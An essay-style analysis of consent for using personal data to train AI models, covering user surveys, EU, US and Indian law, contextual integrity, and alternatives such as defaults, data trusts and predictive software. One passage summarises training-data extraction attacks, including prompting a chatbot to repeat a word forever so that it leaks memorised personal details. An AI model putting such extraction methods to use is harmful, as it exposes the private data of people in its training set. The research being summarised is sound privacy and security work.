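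Many users do not know how language model services handle their data. *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, by Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, reports on a study of 157 American adults, about 90% of whom had used ChatGPT. When asked what happens to the text people type into a language model, 48% said it is used to train future models and 22% did not know. Almost half were unfamiliar with the services' privacy policies.

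### Posts on a platform

Meta began training AI models on Europeans' public posts and comments on 27 May 2025. It excluded users under 18 and sent notices beforehand, by email and in its apps, with a link to an objection form. It gave American users no such form. In November 2025, LinkedIn followed for members in the European Union, the United Kingdom and several other places, with a setting that allows training by default.

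A post can also reach a developer separate from the platform. In February 2024 Reddit agreed to supply its users' posts to Google for uses that include training AI models. Someone who joined Reddit in 2012 to ask about a rash cannot keep her question on the site while withholding it from Google.

Objecting to Meta's use of personal data for AI training covers only what a person posts herself. Meta has acknowledged that it may still use information about people who object, or who have no account, if somebody else shares it, for example when a friend publicly posts a photograph of them.

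### Pages copied from the web

People whose data is scraped from web pages have the least say. They often do not know about the scraping, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which the Board opened for consultation in July 2026. A developer may not have to inform them individually if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

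According to the guidelines, private companies often rely on legitimate interest as their legal ground. The developer must have a legitimate interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and check that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it. Precautions such as leaving out certain sources or kinds of data and replacing names early on help the developer pass this last test.

The EDPB also suggests excluding websites that clearly oppose scraping. That gives the choice to whoever runs the website, not to the people it describes, such as a woman whose divorce features in a stranger's blog. The American court in the DoubleClick case similarly considered the website's permission rather than the visitor's.

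Since the developer does not rely on her consent, her preferences matter only in the balancing test, as evidence of what people expect and would mind.

### When a private message becomes training text

Suppose Ruth writes to her friend Ana about her own depression and her husband's debts. Ana pastes the message into an AI service and asks how to reply, and her settings let the service train on her conversations. Comparing the two exchanges on Nissenbaum's five parts of an information flow shows how much has changed.

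| Part | Ruth's message to Ana | The same words as training text |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ruth | Ana |
| Subject | Ruth and her husband | Ruth and her husband |
| Recipient | Ana | The developer, and possibly people who use its models |
| Type of information | Her health and their money | The same, unless the developer removes identifying details |
| Terms | Confidence between friends | The developer's terms, which Ana accepted |

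If consent is a permission, Ana can waive only her own rights. Ruth never saw the switch, and her husband may not even know about the message to Ana. Asking Ana more clearly, or leaving the switch off by default, would not help Ruth or her husband.

The rules protecting a patient's information also change when she pastes a letter from her doctor into an AI system. The information is mostly hers to pass on, but the doctor has a professional duty to keep it confidential, whereas the developer has only its own terms, which it can revise. The letter may also contain information about other people, such as her mother's cancer.

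Training also makes the purpose open-ended. Ana wanted help with a reply, but the developer can use the text to build a general model that its customers use to write software, mark essays or sort job applications. A defender of training can answer that none of these customers learns anything about Ruth, because the model has only learned a little more about how worried people write to their friends.

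That is probably true of most messages, but not all. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to reproduce more than 600 passages from its training data word for word. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document. Two years later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it output training text instead, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

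OpenAI has since blocked that trick, and developers now remove duplicate passages, which models are more likely to memorise. Both experiments show that strangers can become recipients, but they were deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often an ordinary user would come across Ruth's message. Neither Ruth nor Ana can find out in advance whether strangers will see her words.

### Why withdrawing consent does not undo training

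Each training passage slightly changes a vast number of weights, and later passages change them again. Nothing records how much of any weight is due to Ruth's message, so the developer cannot subtract its effect. The developer can delete the message from its stored data, but this does not change a model already trained on it.

The only sure way to remove a message's influence on a trained model is to train the model again without it, which can cost more than $100 million for a leading model. Cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust a finished model so that it no longer reproduces particular material, but they can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the material they were meant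 to forget. This rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by storing the weights less precisely, as people often do to run them more cheaply. Developers can also filter a model's output, but the information remains in the weights.

Anthropic and LinkedIn both state in their terms that turning off their AI training setting stops future training on a user's data but does not affect training that has already happened.

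Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a May 2026 draft of the EU's Digital Omnibus bill, which addresses sensitive data, such as health information, that ends up in a model. If erasing the data would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the developer would have to protect the data from further use instead.

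Regulators can order a company to delete a trained model. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete the facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. The EDPB has said that European regulators may also order deletion in some cases. But these orders are penalties for companies that broke the law, and a regulator is unlikely to order the deletion of a model used by millions because one person withdrew consent.

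AI training strengthens the fourth premise of the argument against blanket consent, that people cannot easily correct a mismatch afterwards, more than the other three. The effect may fade, since developers replace their models every year or so, and a withdrawal of consent can take effect in the next model if the developer also removes the text from its stored data. But if a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the old model may stay in use indefinitely.

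### What people accept

Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg's main experiment, published in 2026, tested how people respond to training when they know about it. Each of the 157 participants read 12 descriptions of research studies that involved talking to a language model, drawn from a pool of 864. The descriptions varied seven features:

- the topic, either film recommendations or medical advice;
- the operator of the model, either OpenAI or the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research;
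- whether the researchers would remove identifying details, fully, partly or not at all;
- how long they would keep the conversation;
- whether it would help train the model, either to improve its accuracy or to tailor its answers to the participant;
- whether only the original researchers could reuse it, or partners in industry too;
- whether the participant would hear about or have a say in later uses.

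Participants were willing to join 61.4% of the studies. Anonymity affected their willingness by far the most, with a test statistic of 270, compared with 6.6 for training. These statistics are directly comparable because anonymity and training each had three versions. Participants were also more willing to discuss films than medical advice, and less willing if the researchers would keep the conversation indefinitely rather than delete it after two months.

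Participants were slightly more willing to join a study if the model would use their conversation to tailor its answers to them than if it would not learn from the conversation at all. Using the conversation to improve the model's accuracy made no significant difference to willingness, though participants rated such studies as more useful and more appropriate. One participant thought it "silly for people to be concerned" about anonymised data.

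The model's operator made no difference overall, although people were less willing to discuss medical advice with OpenAI's model than with the government agency's when their data would not be used to improve the model. One participant did "not trust OpenAI in the slightest", but this view was apparently not typical.

Several things may have made training look more acceptable than it would in everyday life. Participants had just read an introduction that described language models as continuously learning from data. They had signed up to a website where people answer surveys for money, so they were used to selling information about themselves. Tailored answers also benefit the person who supplies the data more directly than general training does.

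People disliked studies that would not ask for further consent to later uses of their data, but their willingness to take part did not differ significantly whether they would be told about these uses, could opt out or had to opt in. People in Gerdon's survey also rated opt-in and opt-out about equally. Alzughbi and colleagues conclude that people want to know about later uses but don't need to control them.

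The study can't support that conclusion about training, because the consent options concerned other uses of the data. A participant could not agree to join a study while refusing to let her conversation train the model.

The researchers also report that the form of consent people prefer depends on the combination of features. For example, when a model would use identifiable conversations to improve its accuracy, people were more comfortable with an opt-in than with only being informed. These findings need more caution. The researchers list 19 significant results, but testing every pair and trio of the seven features against all six of the study's ratings would take 336 tests, and about 17 of those would come out significant by chance.

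A survey about a real company gave a very different result. In a 2025 poll of 1,000 German users of Meta's platforms, commissioned by noyb, only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI. Some of the gap arises because people can agree to a study's data practices without wanting them. The sponsors also differed, and a conversation with a research chatbot is easier to give up than ten years of posts. Together, the results suggest that people's attitudes to training depend heavily on whose model it is and what they get out of it, so a single consent setting would represent them poorly.

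### European rules that do without consent

In December 2024, at the request of the Irish regulator, the EDPB issued an opinion on AI models. It accepted that developers may rely on legitimate interest if they pass the same three-part test that its later guidelines apply to scraping. Regulators should consider whether people could reasonably expect the use, given whether the data was public, where it came from and how the person was connected to the company. Mentioning the use in a privacy policy is not enough to show that people could expect it. The EDPB also held that a model is not anonymous merely because it stores weights instead of text. The developer must show that the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant.

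In May 2025, a German court applied the legitimate-interest test to Meta's plan to train AI on public posts. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia had asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on 23 May, four days before Meta planned to start. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that users' interests did not outweigh Meta's. The posts were already public, Meta had taken steps to remove direct identifiers, and users could object or make their posts private. This was a preliminary assessment in urgent proceedings, so it doesn't bind other courts.

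The public availability of the posts is a weaker justification for the training than the court suggests. In Nissenbaum's framework, when a developer copies a public post, the type of information stays the same, but the recipient and the terms of sharing change. Users' ability to object is a better justification, but it helps only those who noticed Meta's message, not the people they wrote about.

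#### The Omnibus clause on AI

The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus included a new Article 88c of the GDPR that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, describes the article as a bargain in which developers would get a clear legal basis and people would get more information and an unconditional right to object. Barczentewicz favours the reform, partly because the EDPB's 2024 opinion left so much to regulators' discretion.

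The member states removed the clause in April 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported the decision, though its headline was out of date within six months. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining the draft, gives the reasons. Data protection authorities had already confirmed that developers could rely on legitimate interest, so the clause would add no certainty. Singling out one technology would conflict with the GDPR's technological neutrality, and naming one legal ground might suggest that it ranked above the others. The note also warns that an unconditional right to object could be technically hard to implement.

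According to Barczentewicz, much of the clause had moved into the bill's preamble by May, without the unconditional right to object. In September, noyb's *AI* (2026) drew attention to a leaked draft from Ireland, which by then chaired the Council. The draft returned the clause to the main text as Article 88bis. The member states approved a version of the clause on 21 October.

According to Cornelißen, the October text would let companies use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent, but they would still have to weigh their interest against the person's. The ordinary right to object would apply. Training data could include sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.

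The Council's position is not yet law. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, but not necessarily because of this clause. Germany mainly objected that the text protected trade secrets too weakly and, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also wanted an impact assessment. noyb lists Germany among the clause's supporters.

noyb argues that the October text would make any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including data about people who were never customers of an AI company and things people typed into chats decades ago. It is right that the clause covers these people and that companies would not have to ask them. The claim that such uses would be lawful automatically seems too strong, because on Cornelißen's reading the balancing test remains. But noyb makes a fair point about the safeguards, since the ones that the text mentions already apply under the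 existing GDPR.

The main loss is the unconditional right to object. Under the ordinary right, a person must object on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the company may continue if it has compelling reasons that override hers. Only the Commission's version would have let people object without a good reason, as they can when they refuse consent. The October text restores the benefits the Commission proposed for developers but omits the protections people were to get in return.

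Supporters of the clause worry about competition. The industry group EAIF (2026) argues that legal uncertainty leads European developers to train their models outside the EU. If the Council was right in April that the clause adds nothing to what regulators already accept, supporters and critics both exaggerate its importance. Cornelißen, however, notes that lawyers have disputed whether developers may rely on legitimate interest, and the clause would settle the question in the developers' favour.

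Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. They apply privacy rules for a living, so they may value consent more than most people do.

According to Ströbele Romero, critics call the clause a "Pauschalerlaubnis", or blanket permission. With blanket consent, each person still makes a choice, however crude. Under the clause, legislators would choose for everybody, and an individual who wanted an exception would have to argue for it.

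### The United States and India

Under American law, a company generally needs no legal ground for using personal data unless a particular law restricts the use. The main federal limit is the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices. In February 2024, the FTC warned that a company could break the law by quietly changing its terms to allow AI training on data it had already collected.

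State privacy laws add some rights, but they are poorly suited to AI training. California's right to opt out covers the sale of data and its sharing for advertising, so it does not stop a company from training on its own users' chats. The state's law also does not cover information that people have lawfully made public, which includes much of the scraped web. Since January 2026 California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information, but this requirement does not give people a way to refuse.

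India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is stricter about chats than either of the other systems. It requires consent to use personal data, apart from a list of permitted uses such as medical emergencies, and has no general equivalent of legitimate interest. The consent must be free, specific, informed and unconditional, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. If a person asks a chatbot about a train timetable, she shares her question to get an answer, so training on it would apparently need separate consent. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months to comply.

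India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act does not apply to information that a person has made public herself. Developers can therefore scrape an Indian blogger's account of her own illness without asking her. The exemption does not cover what she writes about her sister's illness, because her sister did not publish it. The distinction makes sense, but a program that copies millions of pages has no reliable way to separate what authors disclose about themselves from what they disclose about others.

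### Whether developers should have to ask

The best argument against requiring consent is that developers can't get it for data scraped from the web. A page about a village football club may name thirty people and give contact details for none of them. To ask for their consent, a developer would have to identify them and find their addresses, and so collect far more personal data than the page contained. A strict consent rule would in practice ban training on most pages that mention living people.

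This argument does not extend to chats or posts, because the company has an account for each user and can ask her on screen. Anthropic did so in 2025, and the remaining question was whether the switch allowing training should start on or off. Starting it off would bring in much less data. But many shoppers in the gift-card experiment kept whichever card they were handed, which suggests that much of the extra data from a switch that starts on comes from people who made no real choice.

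Refusals could also skew the training data. If people's refusals depend on their personal histories, as the Vermont survey suggests, a model trained only on willing people's data would learn less about those with reasons to be wary, and might work less well for them. At the rates of willingness in the American biobank survey (71% for white and 49% for Black respondents), for example, a population that was 87% white and 13% Black would produce a donor group only about 9% Black.

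The evidence for this kind of skew is weaker for AI companies than for hospitals. In Vermont, students' race and childhood adversity were associated with more discomfort with some institutions (including, for adversity, doctors), but not with more discomfort with social media platforms or companies they buy from. Selective refusal is therefore a bigger concern for a model trained on medical records than for one trained on social media posts.

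Training data is already skewed, because people who write a lot in public are not typical of everyone else. Developers can fill gaps in other ways, such as paying people from under-represented groups to contribute. Using people's data against their wishes so that a model will represent them better may benefit them, but it also makes them bear the risk, which is an odd way to treat people whose wariness may come from earlier mistreatment.

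Even an opt-out usually applies one choice to all of a person's conversations. If someone has a hundred chats with an assistant in a year, she might happily let the developer train on the 80 about cooking and spreadsheets, but not on the 20 about her health and her marriage. Allowing training goes against her wishes for 20 chats and opting out does so for 80, although she may well care more about the 20. She can use temporary chats for the sensitive topics if she knows in advance where a conversation is going, but a question about a spreadsheet can turn into one about a divorce.

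The same switch also covers every use of the finished model. Like the biobank donors who objected to particular kinds of research, a user might want to help improve a model for schools and hospitals but not one that an army uses to choose targets. If the developer sells the same model to all of them, no account setting lets her make that choice.

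## Alternatives to a single agreement

### Rules drawn from the norms of each context

Nissenbaum proposes rules for the web that users could not waive by clicking "I agree." They would limit what data a site may collect, whom it may share the data with, and on what terms. Ballot secrecy works in a similar way in most democracies. A voter cannot give her employer permission to watch her fill in a ballot, because an employer who could ask for permission could also pressure her to give it.

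Under contextual integrity, an evaluator first lists the five parts of a new practice's information flow and compares them with what people in that setting already expect. Any departure counts against the practice but is not enough to reject it. The evaluator then asks whose interests the practice serves, how it affects values such as fairness and freedom of speech, and whether it helps the setting do its job. A hospital that reports a case of measles to public health officials could pass this test even if the patient objected. A hospital that sold diagnoses to advertisers would fail, since patients who expected this might lie to their doctors or stay away.

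Rules like these vary by context but treat everyone within a context the same. That is reasonable when people mostly agree, as they did in Martin and Nissenbaum's study of what companies do with data. When people disagree, a patient who would happily sell her diagnosis can't, and the rules don't help a patient who dislikes her hospital's ordinary sharing.

Someone also has to decide which norm applies. Nissenbaum once compared searching the web to looking things up in a public library, and concluded that search engines should keep searches confidential, as librarians do. Prégent (2025), in *Why you should not use CI to evaluate socially disruptive technology*, notes that a 2012 FTC report and a 2014 report by the US President's science advisers drew on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (CI). But she objects that norms get their authority from the setting that shaped them, so a library's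 norms have no authority on the web. She also argues that choosing which norm deserves to prevail is a subjective judgement, even within one setting.

Comparing a search engine to a library can also justify weaker privacy protection. Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, recalls handing over his driving licence when he took his son to get a library card. By the same comparison, a search engine could demand identification from everyone who uses it.

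Nissenbaum has accepted that the old norms are sometimes impossible to find, and in later work she lets evaluators skip the comparison and go straight to interests, values and purposes. This answers the objection about libraries but leaves more to judgement, because people rank freedom, security and wealth differently and the theory does not rank them.

Existing norms can be unjust. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, American lenders commonly asked married women about birth control and their plans for children. A test based on what people expected of lenders in 1970 would have found nothing wrong with those questions. Van de Poel (2022) objects in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* that contextual integrity is conservative, which is a problem when a technology reinforces old injustices without breaking any norm.

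In *Balancing Caution and the Need for Change* (2023), Elizabeth O'Neill defends a version of the theory that covers values besides privacy. In her view, the presumption in favour of a norm is stronger for old norms than for recent ones, and weaker where people understand well what the norm does or where circumstances have changed a lot. An evaluator can overturn even an ancient norm that no longer serves people's ends, and can also reject the ends themselves. An evaluator could therefore have condemned the lenders' questions, but only if they already thought that women should get credit on equal terms.

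#### The Trojan horse argument

Diamantis is mainly worried about the courts. He expects contextual integrity to act like a Trojan horse, a program that looks useful but hides a malicious function, if judges adopt it as a legal test. Even neutral judges would have to choose between rival descriptions of the same setting. Nissenbaum sees people who use Google as researchers, but Google could call them customers, or the product it offers to advertisers. The side with more money can hire better lawyers and experts to argue for its description.

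Companies can also change a practice a little at a time, so that each step seems normal and the norm gradually changes too. Judges' mistakes would add up in companies' favor, because a company that loses can adjust the practice and try again, while a win may make the practice so familiar that later users have no older norm to appeal to.

These objections are strongest against open-ended tests that judges apply case by case. A statute barring pharmacies from selling purchase records to insurers would leave much less to argue about. Diamantis thinks industry influences legislators more easily than judges, which may be true, but a specific rule is harder to erode once it exists. Like companies, a regulator such as California's attorney general can go to court repeatedly. Gradual change also defeats consent, as Facebook users found when Meta added AI development to an agreement they had made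 years earlier.

Diamantis offers no rival theory and accepts that contextual integrity may still be the best one available. He suggests judging each setting from one party's point of view, ranking the values that matter, and banning a few practices altogether, such as facial recognition in public places. Such bans, which resemble the secret ballot, are the easiest of his changes to apply, but they suit only practices that nearly everyone would reject or that do serious harm.

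### Defaults for each type of recipient

For uses that some people want and others don't, Lovato and colleagues propose default privacy settings based on the ranking of recipients in their survey, which each person could change. For the Vermont students, the defaults would allow sharing with the seven recipients from friends to financial institutions and block it with the other ten. Lovato and colleagues also want platforms to show users which types of institution receive their data and what kinds of data. Without this, people could not tell which settings to change.

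The defaults account for differences between contexts, and students can make exceptions to account for differences between people. If a student held the average view of every recipient, the defaults would remove all seven mismatches that a blanket refusal leaves. But real students' answers about the nine recipients near neutral were so divided that the average student would need to make at least two exceptions.

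Averages are a much worse guide for people with unusual histories. Sharing with relatives looks like one of the safest defaults because most of the Vermont students were comfortable with it, but it could reveal a student's address to an uncle who abused her. The average doesn't show the extra discomfort of students with difficult childhoods. Counting mismatches doesn't show it either, because a setting that exposes her to her uncle counts no more than one that mildly annoys a classmate by sharing with a non-profit.

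A student can change the setting if she knows about it. But suppose one student in ten needed an exception for relatives, and 42% of those students kept the default, about the same as the share of shoppers who would have kept whichever gift card they were given. A university with 10,000 students would then share 420 people's data against their wishes. The real figure might be lower, because someone with a reason to be afraid would try harder to find the setting than a shopper would try for $2.

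A platform could instead tailor the defaults to each person's background, but it would first have to ask new users whether anyone had abused them as children, or whom they are attracted to. A simpler approach would be to consider the consequences of a mistake when choosing each default. Sharing an address with relatives could be off by default, which would slightly inconvenience most users but protect the few for whom it matters most.

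Cofone argues that defaults meant to protect people from their own impatience may be misdirected. A default for each recipient mainly saves people from answering questions they have no time to consider, so his objection has less force here. A bigger limitation is that these defaults ignore purpose, which mattered about three times as much as the recipient to the Americans in the survey by Vitak and colleagues. An employee might accept her employer using her data for payroll but not searching her messages for signs of stress. Separate settings for the two uses would suit her better, but they would give everyone another question to answer.

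### Software that predicts each person's choice

Language models can try to predict what a particular person wants in a particular situation, so in principle they can handle the combination of person and context. Guo and colleagues tested 12 models on their participants' answers. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, at 72.45% when given six earlier situations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 71.98%.

Without any earlier answers, the two models were right 61.87% and 60.57% of the time. Using a person's earlier answers added up to 11.41 percentage points, and most of the benefit came from the first few situations. GPT-5.4 gained 5.7 points between one earlier situation and four, but only 1.4 points between four and six. It was also less accurate where participants disagreed most with each other (69%) than where they agreed most (76%), although personal predictions are useful because people disagree.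 Both models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

#### Two kinds of mistake

A wrong disclosure is a predicted yes when the person said no, and a wrong refusal is the reverse. The table shows how often each model made these mistakes with no earlier answers and with answers from six earlier situations. Wrong disclosures are shown as a percentage of the messages people refused, and wrong refusals as a percentage of those they accepted.

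| Model and type of message | Wrong disclosures, no history | Wrong disclosures, six situations | Wrong refusals, no history | Wrong refusals, six situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: vague, identifies nobody | 69% | 66% | 27% | 10% |
| Claude: some detail, partly identifies | 44% | 37% | 37% | 27% |
| Claude: full detail, fully identifies | 16% | 7% | 70% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4: vague, identifies nobody | 80% | 57% | 15% | 13% |
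| GPT-5.4: some detail, partly identifies | 16% | 31% | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4: full detail, fully identifies | 2% | 10% | 91% | 55% |

Giving a model information about a person did not always make it more careful. For the most revealing messages, GPT-5.4 made far fewer wrong refusals but more wrong disclosures. Of the 12 models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 made fewer mistakes of both kinds for all nine versions.

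In 433 cases, a model got all nine answers wrong. In 261 of them, it predicted that the person would refuse every version when they had accepted them all, and in 64 it made the opposite mistake. In one case, a coach was telling a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. GPT-5.4 relied on the norm that coaches should keep such information confidential and predicted that the participant would refuse every version, but the participant had accepted all nine.

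#### What 72% means over 100 decisions

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes 100 decisions like these for a woman who would say yes to 50 and no to 50. It would get about 72 right. If we weight its error rates by how often participants accepted each version, about 14 of the 28 mistakes would be disclosures she would have refused, and the rest would withhold information she would have shared. An assistant that handled ten such messages a day would make those 14 or so wrong disclosures in ten days.

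A program that always refused would wrongly refuse 50 times but would never disclose anything against her wishes. The model avoids 36 of those wrong refusals but makes 14 wrong disclosures. It is therefore the better choice only if she thinks a wrong disclosure is less than about two and a half times as bad as a wrong refusal, which she might think about her dinner plans but not about a diagnosis.

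#### Whether a predicted yes is consent

A correct prediction that a user would agree is not consent, just as a car owner's unspoken willingness to lend her car is not permission to take it. The user could authorise the software to answer for her, but her permission would then come from that authorisation, which is itself a broad agreement given in advance. It would mean little unless she knew how the software decides and could stop it. It is also doubtful that the software's answers would count as a "specific" indication of her wishes under the GDPR.

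Predicting a refusal avoids this problem, because a refusal doesn't release anyone from a duty. Software could therefore refuse on its own and ask her about everything else. In the example, Claude would predict 50 yeses, including the 14 wrong ones. If it asked her about those 50 and refused the rest without asking, she could catch every wrong disclosure while answering half as many questions. Claude would still refuse 14 disclosures she wanted, and by the fortieth question she might be tapping yes without reading.

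Prediction also requires a record of private choices. In Guo and colleagues' main test, each earlier answer came with a description of the situation, such as a friend's family crisis, so a real record like this would reveal whom someone confides in and what she keeps from them. Replacing the descriptions with labels for how detailed and identifying each message was lowered Claude's accuracy from 72% to 69%. Keeping only the yes-or-no answers lowered it to 67%. This loss of accuracy seems modest given how much less the record reveals, although the model must still see each new situation.

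Keeping the record on a person's own device would protect it better, but the smaller models that could run there were less accurate. The four smallest, with 8 or 9 billion weights, were right 58% to 63% of the time when given the full descriptions. The large models did about as well without any information about the person. Someone who wants the more accurate predictions may therefore have to send a company the record of what she prefers not to share.

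### Deciding together

Norms, defaults and predictions can all fail to protect people whose data someone else gives away. In the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, about 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook, and its developer obtained data on up to 87 million people, most of them friends of those who took the quiz. A setting that perfectly matched the quiz takers' wishes would not have protected their friends.

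#### Distributed consent

Lovato, Allard and colleagues (2022), in *Limits of Individual Consent and Models of Distributed Consent in Online Social Networks*, proposed letting people make their consent depend on their contacts' choices. For example, a user might share her posts only with friends who have also barred outside apps from their accounts. In their simulations, large groups could stay connected and keep their data private even if relatively few people adopted the system.

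Distributed consent handles differences between people who are connected, which individual settings ignore. But the researchers acknowledge that it does not apply to data that leaves the platform. It could also put pressure on friends and relatives. Someone who wants to keep seeing her sister's photographs may have to adopt her sister's settings, so her consent would not be entirely free.

#### Data trusts

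In a data trust, trustees make decisions about data on members' behalf. *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) describes how members could entrust their data rights to the trustees, including the rights to see their data, erase it and object to its use. The trustees would negotiate with companies for all members at once, and trust law would require them to put the members' interests first. People could choose between trusts with different aims, such as one that supports medical research and one that refuses nearly all uses of data.

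People could choose different data trusts, which would handle some of the variation in their preferences, and the trustees would deal with each context as it arose. The trustees could also consider what one member's data reveals about another, which no individual member has to do. But joining a trust is itself a blanket agreement. It is better than Meta's because trustees owe members a duty of loyalty, though they might still make decisions that members would not have made. Lawyers also disagree about whether people can hand over their GDPR rights in this way.

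Any collective decision will go against some members' wishes. In 2002, the Navajo Nation placed a moratorium on genetic research in its territory. Such a ban protects people whose relatives' samples would reveal something about them, but it also stops a member who wants to take part. In the Havasupai case, the tribal council approved a narrower range of research than the individual consent form did, and keeping to the council's approval would have prevented the later studies.

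#### India's consent managers

India's data protection act lets people give, review and withdraw consent through a consent manager, a registered company that runs a platform covering many organisations. Under rules issued in 2025, the manager must act on the person's behalf and avoid conflicts of interest with the organisations that want the data. It must not be able to read the data that passes through its platform, and it must keep a record of consents for at least seven years. Registration was due to open in November 2026.

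A consent manager would make mismatches easier to correct. Someone could see in one place that a lender still had access to her bank statements, and withdraw her consent. This weakens the fourth premise of the argument against blanket consent for future uses, although withdrawing consent would not undo past uses.

Consent managers handle shared data less well than trusts or distributed consent would, because they carry out each user's instructions separately. If Ana agreed to share Ruth's message, the manager would pass on Ana's consent without consulting Ruth. Using a manager would not by itself reduce the number of consent questions. Its records would also show which banks, clinics and shops a person deals with, even if the manager couldn't read the data.

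### Asking when the data becomes relevant

A system could also ask for consent later, when people know what the data is for. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a browser extension built to study how people's opinions of a chatbot's answers change. BITE records the sites a person visits, with page titles and times, on her own computer. Suppose she asks a chatbot about a trip and later opens a booking confirmation in her email. If the email shares enough words with the earlier conversation, the extension asks whether she will share her browsing on the relevant sites from the time between the two. She could agree for the trip and refuse for a job application.

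This handles variation in both context and time. When she gets the request, she knows which days it covers and what happened on them, so she can judge it much better than when she installed the extension. She also answers with her current preferences, which may have changed since then.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks and rated 71 chatbot conversations, once immediately and again an average of 44 hours later. Their trust in the chatbot's answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. The ratings did not directly measure privacy preferences, and the group was very small, but the results suggest that people's opinions can change within days once they have used or checked what they were told. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy before a colleague said the policy no longer existed.

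However, the extension has to read people's chatbot conversations and emails to detect when to ask. A data broker does not have this access, and most people would not want to give it. Even if a broker could detect the right moment another way, it would have to send a request for every new use of an old record, and many biobank donors disliked such repeated requests. The approach therefore seems best suited to rare, sensitive uses of data that is still on a person's own device.

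### Revising an earlier disclosure

Cofone argues that people should be able to revise their decision after the data has left the device. He defends the European right to be forgotten as a way to reverse disclosures that people made without knowing the risks. In the *Google Spain* case of 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can ask a search engine to remove links to information about them that is "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant". Most European requests concern true, lawfully published information, so the right mainly helps people who no longer want an old fact to define them and does relatively little to correct errors.

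This right allows for changes in people's preferences over time, unlike an agreement with no end date. It does not apply when freedom of expression, a legal obligation or a task in the public interest requires the information to stay available. For example, a politician could not expect to hide a recent fraud conviction. Removing a link from the search results for someone's name also leaves the original page online, and it cannot make people forget what they have already read.

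Cofone wants to extend the right to cover what language models write when someone enters a person's name. A model can combine scattered facts into a profile and paraphrase an old story without linking to it, so removing links would not be enough. A developer could filter such answers, but if it has published the model's weights, anyone could run a copy without the filter and still get the story.
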